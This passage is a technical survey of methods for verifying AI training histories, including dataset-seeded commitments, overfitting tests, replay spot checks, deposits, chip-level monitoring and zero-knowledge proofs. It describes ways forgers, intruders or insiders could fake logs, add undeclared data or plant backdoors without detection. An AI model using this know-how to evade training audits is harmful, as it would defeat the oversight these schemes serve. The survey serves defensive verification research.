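*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) ties the seed directly to the dataset. It addresses a problem called *Proof-of-Training-Data*, which has a stricter standard than proof-of-learning because a solution must stop any forger with a feasible amount of computation, including one who uses more than honest training takes.

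The trainer hashes each example d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand ),

where ∘ means joining end to end. The seed s then generates the starting weights and the order of the data through public algorithms. The trainer also sets aside the last examples in that order as *validation data*, which the model never trains on.

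Changing one character of one document changes the seed, which gives an unrelated order. Suppose a trainer used dataset D* and later wants to claim it used a cleaned-up version, D. The seed of D puts the documents in a different order from the one the model saw, and the checkpoints carry traces of the real order that the verifier can test for. The trainer doesn't have to publish anything before training, because it cannot swap the data later without also changing the claimed order.

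The trainer chooses the 32-bit number s_rand so that it can run several experiments on the same data. It has about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from, and altering a comma in the dataset gives it as many again. With little compute, it can search these for an order that puts a particular document in a particular batch. A search for an order that plants a backdoor looks hopeless, because the trainer would have to train on each order to find out what it does to the finished model. Mixing a public random value into the seed after the trainer has committed to the data would stop it from choosing even which batch a document lands in.

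Choi and colleagues argue, though only informally, that fixing the starting weights makes it hard to reach a chosen final model. The units in a hidden layer can change places, along with their connections, without affecting what the network computes. A layer with 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ such arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to end near any of them. The chance of ending near one particular set of weights is therefore tiny, provided the arrangements lie far apart. They leave open when this condition holds. The argument fails for linear models, where training reaches the same final weights from every start.

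### Testing what the model has just seen

Replaying segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues look for false ones with a cheaper test. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. If L(d, W) is the model's error on example d at checkpoint W, they measure this *overfitting* as

M(d, W) = (average error on the validation data) − L(d, W).

M should jump between the checkpoint before an example's segment and the one after it, then fade as training continues. The researchers found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights that they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also found it in published checkpoints of the Pythia language models, whose developers had released the exact data order. The jump was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

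To test the order, the verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the segment were unrelated to the checkpoint, about half would. In a sample of 100, 70 or more would exceed the median by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

Another version of the test estimates the largest share of a segment that the trainer could have skipped. Skipped examples should behave like validation data, so 10% of them should have jumps in the range of the lowest 10% of validation jumps. If only 1% of the sampled examples fall in that range, the trainer could have skipped at most about 10% of the segment.

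The verifier computes errors on 1% of the data, and needs four sets of them for each segment. Computing an error takes about a third as much work as training on the example, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. This excludes replay, and replaying even one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments would add 5.6%.

When the verifier does replay a segment, Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the average distance that the logged and replayed segments moved. If a forger interpolated the checkpoints and the replay barely moves from the starting one, the score is about 2, the highest possible. This is another defense against the infinitesimal update attack.

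#### Caught and missed

Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the model's overfitting to all the earlier segments vanished at once. They also trained a run to its fifth checkpoint and invented the later ones by interpolating between it and a final model, choosing points that made the validation error look normal. The overfitting test detected the invented checkpoints using 1% of the data. A forger could restore the overfitting by briefly training each invented checkpoint on its claimed segment. Choi and colleagues expect the extra movement of the weights to reveal this forgery, but they did not test it.

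The test detected skipped data well in GPT-2, even when the trainer left out only 5% of a segment. It also worked on the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not on the one with 70 million.

Added data is the main weakness, because the verifier can only test examples the trainer has declared. The researchers added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% computer code from GitHub to one segment, and the overfitting test detected neither addition. Both made the weights move unusually far in that segment, and replaying it confirmed the tampering. A trainer could hide the unusual movement by removing as many declared examples as it adds, but the test for skipped data should then flag the segment. If the additions run through most of the training, replaying a few random segments should find an affected one.

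Choi and colleagues say their method would not detect a modest addition of data to a few segments. They conclude that it cannot yet find inserted backdoors, copyright violations or small direct edits to the weights. An intruder in the training pipeline would want to do these things. The backdoors that Shumailov and colleagues planted by choosing batches could also go undetected inside a segment, because the overfitting test shows only which segment an example belongs to. Most of their models picked up the backdoor after three to five chosen batches, and a GPT-2 segment contains a thousand batches. A verifier would have to replay the segment in the committed order to detect the backdoor.

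The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. If data arrive in stages, the trainer can compute a new seed for each stage, as long as each stage is large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders.

### When nobody committed to anything

Chang and colleagues design for ownership disputes in which the developer published nothing beforehand, so their scheme evaluates the finished logs and uses no commitments. An attack succeeds if the verifier prefers the thief's log to the owner's, but they count only attacks that take less running time than honest training. The attacker is otherwise strong, with access to the stolen model, the owner's full training data and algorithms, and even the random seed.

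Chang and colleagues base their security argument on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can reach the stolen model with less work than the owner, except by building that model into the training algorithm. The second is that finding data that produce a chosen update always takes more work than computing the update, unless the algorithm ignores its data. The first assumption comes close to assuming the answer to the question that Fang and colleagues left open. Under both assumptions, Chang and colleagues prove that an honest log has more *mutual information* between data and checkpoints than a log from a manipulated algorithm, meaning that the checkpoints reveal more about the data.

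They also broke an earlier scheme that needs no training data and checks a log using six statistics of its checkpoints. Their thief starts from the stolen model and trains it on data with some wrong labels, while also pulling it towards an honest random start. Reversing the order of the resulting checkpoints gives a log that appears to run from the random start to the stolen model. With five epochs between checkpoints, the forged log matched the honest one on five statistics and did better on the sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints (0.019 against 0.021).

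Nobody can measure mutual information directly for networks with so many weights, so their verifier uses synthetic data. It trains on a small set of artificial images, starting from the first checkpoint in a stretch of the log, and adjusts the images until training ends near the log's next checkpoints. In the tests this took 300 rounds. The researchers then trained three new models on the images and used the models' average accuracy as the log's score. They compared the honest log with seven forged ones on three networks and both CIFAR datasets.

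With the largest image sets, 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest log was always more accurate than the best forgery, by a factor of 1.07 to 1.41. The best forgery was usually the one with the stolen weights hidden in the training program. With 100 images or fewer on CIFAR-10, a forged log was more accurate than the honest one on every network. Larger sets help but take more computation, and Chang and colleagues leave that trade-off to later work. They report no running times for the verifier, and they name its workload as an obstacle to applying the method to large language models.

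Dated commitments would settle most of these disputes more simply. A thief cannot hide stolen weights in a program it committed to before the theft, and the owner's checkpoint commitments would be older than anything the thief could produce. Checks that rely only on statistics can miss a faked run. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks of up to 500,000 weights and found that none of their statistical detectors rated an invented run that copied genuine gradient statistics as more suspicious than an honest run, while replay did catch it.

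### Undeclared data and declared poison

Later work has mostly attacked a weakness that Choi and colleagues acknowledged in their scheme. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can overfit to all the declared data in the right order and still have trained on something else. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, likewise argues that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data cannot rule out undeclared data or backdoors. The objection is sound, although both sources promote their own systems.

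*OPEN-1B* fixes the order of every addition on the GPUs and across the network, so anyone can replay any step of the distributed run on a single ordinary GPU and get identical bits. Because the replay must match exactly, with no tolerance for small differences, a verifier can detect an undeclared document however small its effect, but only by replaying the step that used it.

Liu and Sharma record every step instead of every thousandth. Each record contains a hash of the batch and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and is chained to the previous record. An undeclared step between two recorded ones would leave the fingerprints mismatched, so a cheating trainer has to hide the extra data inside a declared step, where a random replay can find it. The fingerprint is a hash of the product of the weights and a fixed, narrow matrix, and Liu and Sharma prove that any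 change to the weights that preserves this product must alter many of them. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. The practical version relies on a disguised program that the trainer supposedly cannot imitate or modify, which is a strong assumption because the program runs on a machine that a dishonest trainer would control.

None of these schemes checks the content of the declared data, so if an intruder poisons the dataset before the trainer commits to it, every later check will still pass. But if someone identifies a poisoned document after the model's release, the trainer can search the committed dataset for it and find the training steps that used it. The commitment also prevents the trainer from denying that the document was in the dataset.

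## How many segments must be recomputed, and what that costs

When the trainer has committed to the whole log before anyone draws the audit seed, a forger can escape detection only if the verifier happens to replay none of the false segments. The chance of that depends on how many segments the run has (N), how many are false (m) and how many the verifier draws at random (n).

### The chance of drawing a false segment

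Suppose a log has ten segments, two of them false, and the verifier draws three. The first draw misses both false segments with probability 8/10, the second with probability 7/9 and the third with probability 6/8. All three miss about 47% of the time, so the verifier catches the forger 53% of the time. In general,

P(catch) = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If the verifier draws only a small part of the log, every draw has nearly the same chance m/N of hitting a false segment, and the formula simplifies to

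P(catch) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

N affects the chance of detection only through the share of segments that are false. If a forger has invented half the run, seven checks catch it more than 99% of the time, whether the log has a thousand segments or a million. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to outsourced fine-tuning, gives an example in which a cheat alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation and the client samples 1% of the blocks. Those ten checks have about a 65% chance of catching the cheat.

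Small changes are much harder to catch. The table assumes a log of 10,000 segments.

| False segments | Chance that 100 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,588 |
| 100 | 64% | 294 |
| 300 | 95% | 98 |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 5 |

If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is exactly n/N, so a verifier who wants to catch it 95% of the time has to recompute 95% of the run. Cutting the log into shorter segments helps against large fabrications, because the same amount of computation allows more draws, but the chance of catching a single altered step still equals the share of the run that the verifier recomputes.

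The formulas also assume that a false segment fails whenever the verifier replays it. If it fails only with probability r, the share m/N shrinks to r·m/N. Against the infinitesimal update attack, the original tolerance rule had r = 0, so the verifier could replay every segment without detecting a false one.

### Honest runs that fail

The verifier may also wrongly reject an honest trainer at each replay. If an honest segment fails with probability f and the verifier rejects the run at the first failure, it rejects an honest run with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ after checking n segments. With a false rejection rate of 0.1% per segment and 1,000 checks, the verifier rejects about 63% of honest runs. To keep that below 5% with the same number of checks, f has to be below about 1 in 20,000.

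Confirming such a low false-rejection rate takes many honest replays. Su and colleagues saw no false rejections when they reused their limits on other GPUs, but each test covered only 1,000 honest segments. If the true rate were 0.3% per segment, a test of that size would still show no false rejections about 5% of the time, and 25 checks would reject 7% of honest runs. Their assumed rate of 0.5% for a whole task corresponds to about 0.02% per segment over 25 checks, and confirming it would take some 15,000 honest segments without a false rejection.

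Faulty chips add to the false alarms. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. If Meta missed as many cases as it noticed, an 80-day run would contain about nine segments with unnoticed corruption, and a verifier who recomputed 100 of 10,000 segments would find at least one of them about 9% of the time. Ten deliberately altered segments would show up about as often, so a single mismatch would be weak evidence of an attack.

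One remedy is to reject a run only after several checks fail. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing, an honest run with 1,000 checks has one failure on average and five or more only about 0.4% of the time. Rejecting at five failures would still catch anyone who invented a tenth of the run, since about 100 checks would fail. But this rule can let through a trainer who altered four segments, even if the verifier checks all four.

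A trainer checking its own pipeline can tolerate more false alarms than a court or a paying client. When it finds a mismatch, it investigates, and it can recompute the segment and continue from the correct result. If an outside verifier rejects an honest log, the trainer may lose its payment or its claim to the model.

### What happened in SciCheck's tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks. In SciCheck, one scientist trains a model to a published plan and a second, the verifier, checks the run. The verifier first trains a reference model to the same plan and records statistics of the gradients and weights at every batch. It trains an anomaly detector on these records and uses it to judge the statistics that the first scientist submits. It then draws ten segments of 50 steps and replays them. The error of a replay is its distance from the logged result, divided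 by the distance that the segment moved the weights. The tolerance is ten times the largest error from the verifier's replays of its own run, with a small fixed minimum.

The main experiment used 1,620 training runs of a simple classifier for physics data, an image classifier and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input). Some dishonest scientists flipped the signs of part of each gradient, and others trained on partly corrupted data. Both kinds of tampering affect every segment, and the verifier rejected all of these runs. A third group stopped training early and invented the rest. The table compares the expected and actual numbers of this group's runs that passed ten random checks.

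| Share of the run invented | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result came from the image classifier with 10% of the training invented, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier drew no false segment. In the other, it drew the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks per run would catch at least 95% of runs with 10% invented.

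That loose tolerance comes from the image classifier's convolutions, which the GPU does not reproduce exactly. The tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the segment's movement, depending on the verifier. At 0.84, someone could add a change almost as large as the genuine training and still pass. The verifier also rejected 4.4% of honest image-classifier runs, but no other honest runs.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. For the physics classifier with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6. The ten replays took only 0.38 seconds of that, and most of the rest went to the reference run and the anomaly detector. Yet the replays alone did as well as the whole system on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. The verifier needs some honest training to set its tolerance, but Su and colleagues used only a short stretch.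 A verifier of a frontier model would have good reason to do the same, because a full reference run would cost as much as training the model a second time.

These results are a good check of the arithmetic but a weaker check of security, because none of the forgers tried to construct a log that would pass replay, and the researchers did not build the ledger.

### Where and when to check

Before replaying anything, a verifier can confirm with very little computation that the segments form one chain. The state at the end of each segment should have the same hash as the state at the start of the next, and the last state should match the released model. SciCheck does not yet require this check, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. Su and colleagues require the log to begin with the declared starting model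 and end with the returned one.

It also makes sense to replay the last segment every time, because no later training can wear away a change made there and checking it takes only one more replay. But an attacker who knows this rule can tamper with the segment before it, so it may be better to check all segments near the end of the run at a higher rate. If the verifier uses 50 of 100 checks on the last 500 of 10,000 segments, it has a 10% chance of catching one altered segment there, but only about 0.5% elsewhere. This is worthwhile only if late changes are more valuable to the attacker.

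Checking the largest updates helps in a similar way. A verifier who replays the 100 largest updates and 100 random segments recomputes about 2% of the run. Replaying the largest updates exposes a crude splice, and a forger who keeps the splice smaller than the largest genuine updates still faces the random checks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that any fixed rule for what looks suspicious invites attacks designed to get around it, so checks of the largest updates should supplement the random checks, never replace them.

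Checking during the run saves money when something is wrong. A trainer who discovers a false segment after 80 days may have to repeat everything that followed it, while one who checks each day's segments the next day loses only a day or two. The verifier should still select each segment independently at random, so that it never uses up its checks before the run ends. With 10,000 segments and a 1% chance of checking each, it would usually replay between 80 and 120. Checking earlier doesn't change the chance of catching a single altered segment, which is still 1%.

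### A worked case with 405 billion weights

Llama 3.1's largest version is a useful example because Meta published so much about it. Its learning-rate schedule covers 1,200,000 steps, which this section uses as the length of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the size of its weights in a 16-bit format at about 810 gigabytes. Meta trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so a replay also needs the optimizer state. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, gives 5.29 terabytes for a full checkpoint of a model this size, more than six times the size of the weights alone.

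The table shows the storage needed for several segment lengths. The last column gives the share of the run that a verifier must recompute to have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated a tenth of the run.

| Steps per segment | Segments | Weights only | With optimizer state | Share to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100,000 | 81 PB | 529 PB | 0.03% |
| 120 | 10,000 | 8.1 PB | 53 PB | 0.3% |
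| 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.8 PB | 5.3 PB | 3% |
| 12,000 | 100 | 0.08 PB | 0.5 PB | 25% |

Meta's storage system for this training held 240 petabytes (PB), or 240,000 terabytes. A log with 120-step segments would fill more than a fifth of it, and a log with 12-step segments would not fit.

Large training runs already write checkpoints often enough, but trainers normally have no reason to keep them all. Saving every 120 steps comes to about 130 checkpoints a day. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 processors should save 155 a day to limit what it loses in a crash, and *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's training platform, reports that it typically saves every five minutes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open run of a 65-billion-weight model that saved 360 checkpoints in total. With only 360 segments, the verifier in the table's last column would have to recompute about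 8% of the run.

The trainer can reduce storage in two ways. It can delete the checkpoints of undrawn segments each day, much as SciCheck does each epoch. It then holds one day's checkpoints plus the drawn ones, or about 1.3 petabytes with 120-step segments and 100 draws. If training is bit-exact, the trainer can instead keep every tenth checkpoint and only the hashes of the rest. When the verifier draws a segment, the trainer recomputes its starting state from the last checkpoint saved before it and shows that the hash matches. This cuts storage from 53 petabytes to about 5, but the trainer has to replay four or five extra segments per draw on average.

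Data transfer matters mostly to outside verifiers. With bit-exact training, the verifier needs the starting state of each drawn segment but only a hash of its result, so 100 segments require 529 terabytes. Meta's storage system, which can sustain 2 terabytes a second, would deliver that in under five minutes, while a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take almost five days. The training data for 120 steps is under 10 gigabytes.

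The whole run took 30.84 million GPU-hours, so an average 120-step segment takes about 3,100. Recomputing a hundred segments would take 308,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the run, and cost about $620,000 at the $2 an hour implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3. A 95% chance of catching a single altered segment would cost about $59 million. These figures are based on the average segment, and segments from early in training would cost less because Meta used smaller batches then. Su and colleagues propose a committee whose members each replay every drawn segment, which would multiply the cost by the number of members.

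The verifier can use a smaller cluster than Meta's. MLCommons treats 512 processors as a reasonable minimum for training a model of this size. On 512 GPUs as fast as Meta's, one segment would take about six hours and 100 segments would take 25 days. But a smaller cluster adds numbers in a different order, so the results would match exactly only if the training software fixes the order of additions for any number of GPUs.

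### Deposits and fines

A verifier who can't catch every cheat may still be able to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a client pays R for a training job that costs C. A trainer who fakes a share s of the segments saves sC. If a check exposes the fraud, with probability p, the trainer loses the payment and a deposit D. Honest work pays better when

p · (R + D) > s · C.

Replaying one random segment exposes the fraud with probability s, so the condition becomes R + D > C. Any job that pays more than it costs meets this condition even without a deposit. In this simple model, one random replay is enough to deter a trainer from skipping work.

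Zhao and colleagues build on this idea, which they call *incentive security*. They try to ensure that no attack saves the trainer money, rather than to catch every attack. The trainer must use assigned random seeds, and the verifier replays random stages of the run. For a run of E epochs, they prove that the share of computation needed for verification shrinks in proportion to (log E)/E without a deposit, or 1/E with a deposit about as large as the reward. They say the assigned seeds remove the need for a tolerance that forgers could exploit. But a seed does not fix the order of additions, and they concede that different machines may round differently, so they propose computing in high precision and keeping a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack.

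Verifiers can also skip work. If hardly any trainers cheat, a verifier paid per check can approve every log without replaying anything and will nearly always be right. Zhao and colleagues add a "capture-the-flag" protocol intended to make honest checking profitable even if no trainer ever cheats.

The calculation changes when tampering has a value of its own. If a successful deception is worth V to the trainer beyond the money saved, honesty pays better only when

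p · (R + D) > s · C + (1 − p) · V.

Suppose the job pays $70 million and a trainer could earn $10 million from a third party by altering one of 10,000 segments. With 100 checks, p is 1%. The payment and deposit together would have to exceed $990 million, so the deposit would have to exceed $920 million. Checking more segments reduces the required deposit. In Su and colleagues' much smaller example, it falls from about $2,400 to under $500 when the committee checks 5% of the segments instead of 1%.

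None of this works against a state intruder like the one behind Sunburst. The intruder has no deposit to lose, and an intelligence service may set the value of V. The honest trainer would lose its deposit when the verifier found what the intruder had done. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that one detection permanently destroys trust and that this is a powerful deterrent, which applies to a company that sells training under its own name. An intruder instead risks losing access that may have taken months to gain, and a 1% chance of that is unlikely to worry anyone as patient as the Sunburst attackers.

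The same problem arises on a smaller scale with insiders. Zhao and colleagues mention a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's training of a language model and, by their account, caused a huge loss. A deposit from ByteDance would not have deterred the intern.

### What decentralized networks recompute

Some groups already train models on computers owned by strangers, so they have to deal with dishonest participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over the ordinary internet. Anyone with suitable hardware, which meant at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, could join as a peer. In each round, a peer trained for 30 steps on its assigned data and uploaded a heavily compressed summary of how its weights had changed. The network averaged the selected summaries and began the next round.

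A *validator* checks a peer's contribution without replaying those 30 steps. It runs the model on a few small batches before and after applying the contribution, and scores the peer by how much the error falls. It does this for only a subset of peers in each round and keeps a running ranking to reduce the effect of luck. Every peer also has to pass quick checks, such as being online and in step with the main model. Before averaging, the network rescales the contributions so that none can dominate because of its size. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues introduced this system, called Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), where they used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights and paid the peers in cryptocurrency.

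The validator also gives a peer a negative score if the improvement on its assigned data is smaller than the improvement on other data. This check resembles the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues and helps catch peers who copy someone else's work.

Scoring contributions by usefulness suits a network whose main risk is free riders. It is weaker against a peer with a hidden purpose, whose contribution could lower the error on the test batches and still plant a backdoor. Su and colleagues' steering attack, for example, lowered an image classifier's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

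Replaying a peer's round would be a stronger check, but the validator would need as much computation as the peer used. It would also need the peer's optimizer state, because each peer keeps its own. For 72 billion weights, AdamW's two running averages take about 576 gigabytes at four bytes a number. The validator would have to download that state, which is nearly 300 times the size of the compressed contribution, about 2 gigabytes, that the peer normally uploads.

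Other networks split the model itself, so that each worker computes a few layers and passes its results to the next. *SENTINEL* (2026), which deals with tampering in such networks, reports that an earlier scheme had a duplicate repeat every worker's computation. The duplicates caught every attack in the tests but halved the network's throughput.

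## Proving a training history to an outsider without handing over the model

To replay a segment, the verifier needs the weights, the data and the training code. A company checking its own run for tampering by an intruder has all three, but a regulator or a rival government does not, and a laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to share it. Publishing hashes reveals little, but a verifier can't rerun training from hashes alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rerun segments where neither side can spy on the other, or to replace the rerun with a mathematical proof or a signature from the chip.

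### Replaying in a facility that both sides trust

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. The scheme also covers runs that the trainer never declares. Commitments cannot do this, because a trainer could publish accurate commitments for one model while secretly training another on different machines.

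In this scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses at random moments and hashes the weights in memory. The moments are random because a trainer who knew them in advance could swap in other weights just before. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each hash covers only part of the weights. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and for each hash the trainer must supply hashes of a training log that leads to those weights.

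To check a log, the verifier and the trainer use a cluster that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage:

1. The verifier chooses segments and gives the cluster the hashes that the trainer reported for them.
2. The trainer loads the actual weights, data and settings, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The cluster reruns the segment and compares the result with the part of the weights that the chip recorded, within a tolerance.
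4. The cluster reports only whether the log passed.

The same cluster can test whether the run followed the rules, for instance by scoring the final model on a benchmark. This scheme hides the recomputation but still requires it, and the verifier must draw the same number of segments.

The verifier has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, that the chipmaker's firmware records the weights, and that a registry lists every relevant chip. The trainer has to trust that the cluster leaks nothing. Shavit suggests that a neutral party could run the cluster or both sides could oversee it, and that each type of chip may need its own cluster.

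The number of inspections needed grows with the stock of chips and falls with the size of the run to be caught. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year, while a run 400 times larger would take about 60. Monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

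Shavit presents the design as a list of problems to solve. The hardest is designing a check that works even against a trainer who knows the true log and has spare computing power. The overfitting test that Shavit later developed with Choi and Duvenaud only partly solves this. Shavit also says that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a trainer could not be sure of passing.

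Another problem is that the firmware needs the weights' location in memory. It also cannot easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

### Proving the computation

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer commits to the weights and data, then rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. The proof shows that the trainer knows values that satisfy all the equations. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

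Such proofs work because checking a result can take far less effort than producing it. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, one can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Freivalds' method checks a claimed matrix product AB = C by multiplying a random vector by B and then A, and comparing the result with C times the same vector. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic is exact and the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong C almost never passes. The method fails on ordinary GPU results because the two sides round differently, so proof systems for neural networks usually convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, the proof then covers a close copy of the GPU's computation, not the original.

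#### Proofs of every step

*zkDL* (2023) produced proofs of complete training steps for a small network. Kaizen, a later system, also links the steps. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), each Kaizen proof shows that the current step is correct and that the previous proof was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and its size does not depend on the number of steps.

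For large language models, published step-by-step proofs cover only LoRA, a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the whole LoRA step, including the gradient and the update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model scores, not the training steps. The table gives the reported proving times, which are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware.

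| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full training step, linked to all earlier ones | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds, for the main operations only |

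At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the ResNet runs, would take more than two years. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a VeriLoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A 10,000-step fine-tuning run on a 13-billion-weight model would take about a month to prove on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* claims a proving time of only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but this is hard to judge because Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported.

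These proofs take a lot of computing resources, in large part because they have to cover so many values, including every intermediate result and gradient. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that current methods would multiply the cost of frontier training by about 500,000.

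If the trainer proves every step, the verifier can check the proof in seconds or less instead of recomputing any of the training, and does not risk missing an invalid step because it wasn't sampled. Generating the proof currently takes the trainer far more computation than replaying the run would. Like replay, a proof cannot reveal poisoned data in the committed dataset.

#### Proofs about the finished model

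In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer cannot tune the model to that text. The trainer then proves the model's score on it without revealing the weights. The computation required does not depend on how long training took.

This could help a regulator check a claimed capability, or test whether a model has memorized a particular document. But it gives no evidence about how the model was trained. A thief could commit to stolen weights and prove the same score. A backdoored model would also pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test text. The name "proof of training" covers both kinds of scheme, so it is worth checking which one a claim refers to.

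According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit combines the two. The trainer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request proofs of other facts about the same dataset and weights. This lets them check more, but the trainer still has to spend the compute needed to prove the training.

### Hiding a spot check inside a proof

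In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed making proofs practical at frontier scale by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training run. They have not built the system, and most of their figures are estimates.

Before training, the trainer publishes a combined hash of the starting weights, the dataset and a detailed description of one training step. The description and the model's design stay private. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves one complete training step on them to show that the description matches what the machines do.

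During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes in a chain. The auditor commits to a secret seed at the start and reveals it only once the chain is final. The seed determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The trainer reloads the weights for a chosen step, reruns the step on its own GPUs, and feeds the results into a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The program checks that the numbers match the published hashes and redoes a sample of the arithmetic, including the GPU's rounding.

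Recomputing every entry of the matrix products would take far too long, so the program checks 4,605 random entries of most of them. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

A result with a single wrong entry would usually pass, though an error that spreads to later results has more chances of detection.

#### Taps on the network

All the hashes so far come from the trainer, who could compute a consistent set for a run that never took place on the cluster. The proposal therefore has the auditor install a *tap*, which the trainer does not control, on the cables between machines to hash the traffic as it passes. Training has to be bit-exact, so rerunning a step should produce the same messages, and the proof checks them against the tap's record.

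The tap makes some kinds of cheating very easy to catch. If the trainer runs more steps than it declared, the tap counts too many exchanges between machines. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared and spreads the extra data over separate steps, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps will use examples that are not in the committed dataset. Checking the inputs of Q random steps then catches it with probability

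P(catch) = 1 − α^(−Q).

If a trainer used twice the data it declared, seven checks have a 99% chance of detecting it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a limit on total computation this way would need only $15,000 to $25,000 worth of proofs. Enforcing such a limit is the most promising use of the design, because a trainer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much from breaking it. The design still covers only the cluster with the taps, so finding a secret run elsewhere would need something like Shavit's chip registry.

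The taps cannot record traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Nobody has yet built an open, verified tap that can hash traffic at the required 400 gigabits per second or more. The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, so matching the recorded bytes to the trainer's numbers is unsolved. The security analysis assumes the trainer has not compromised the tap.

#### What the estimates include

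The researchers estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly because of bit-exact training. The estimate assumes that hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5%, which is a target for better software. Their existing version added 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3% to 12%.

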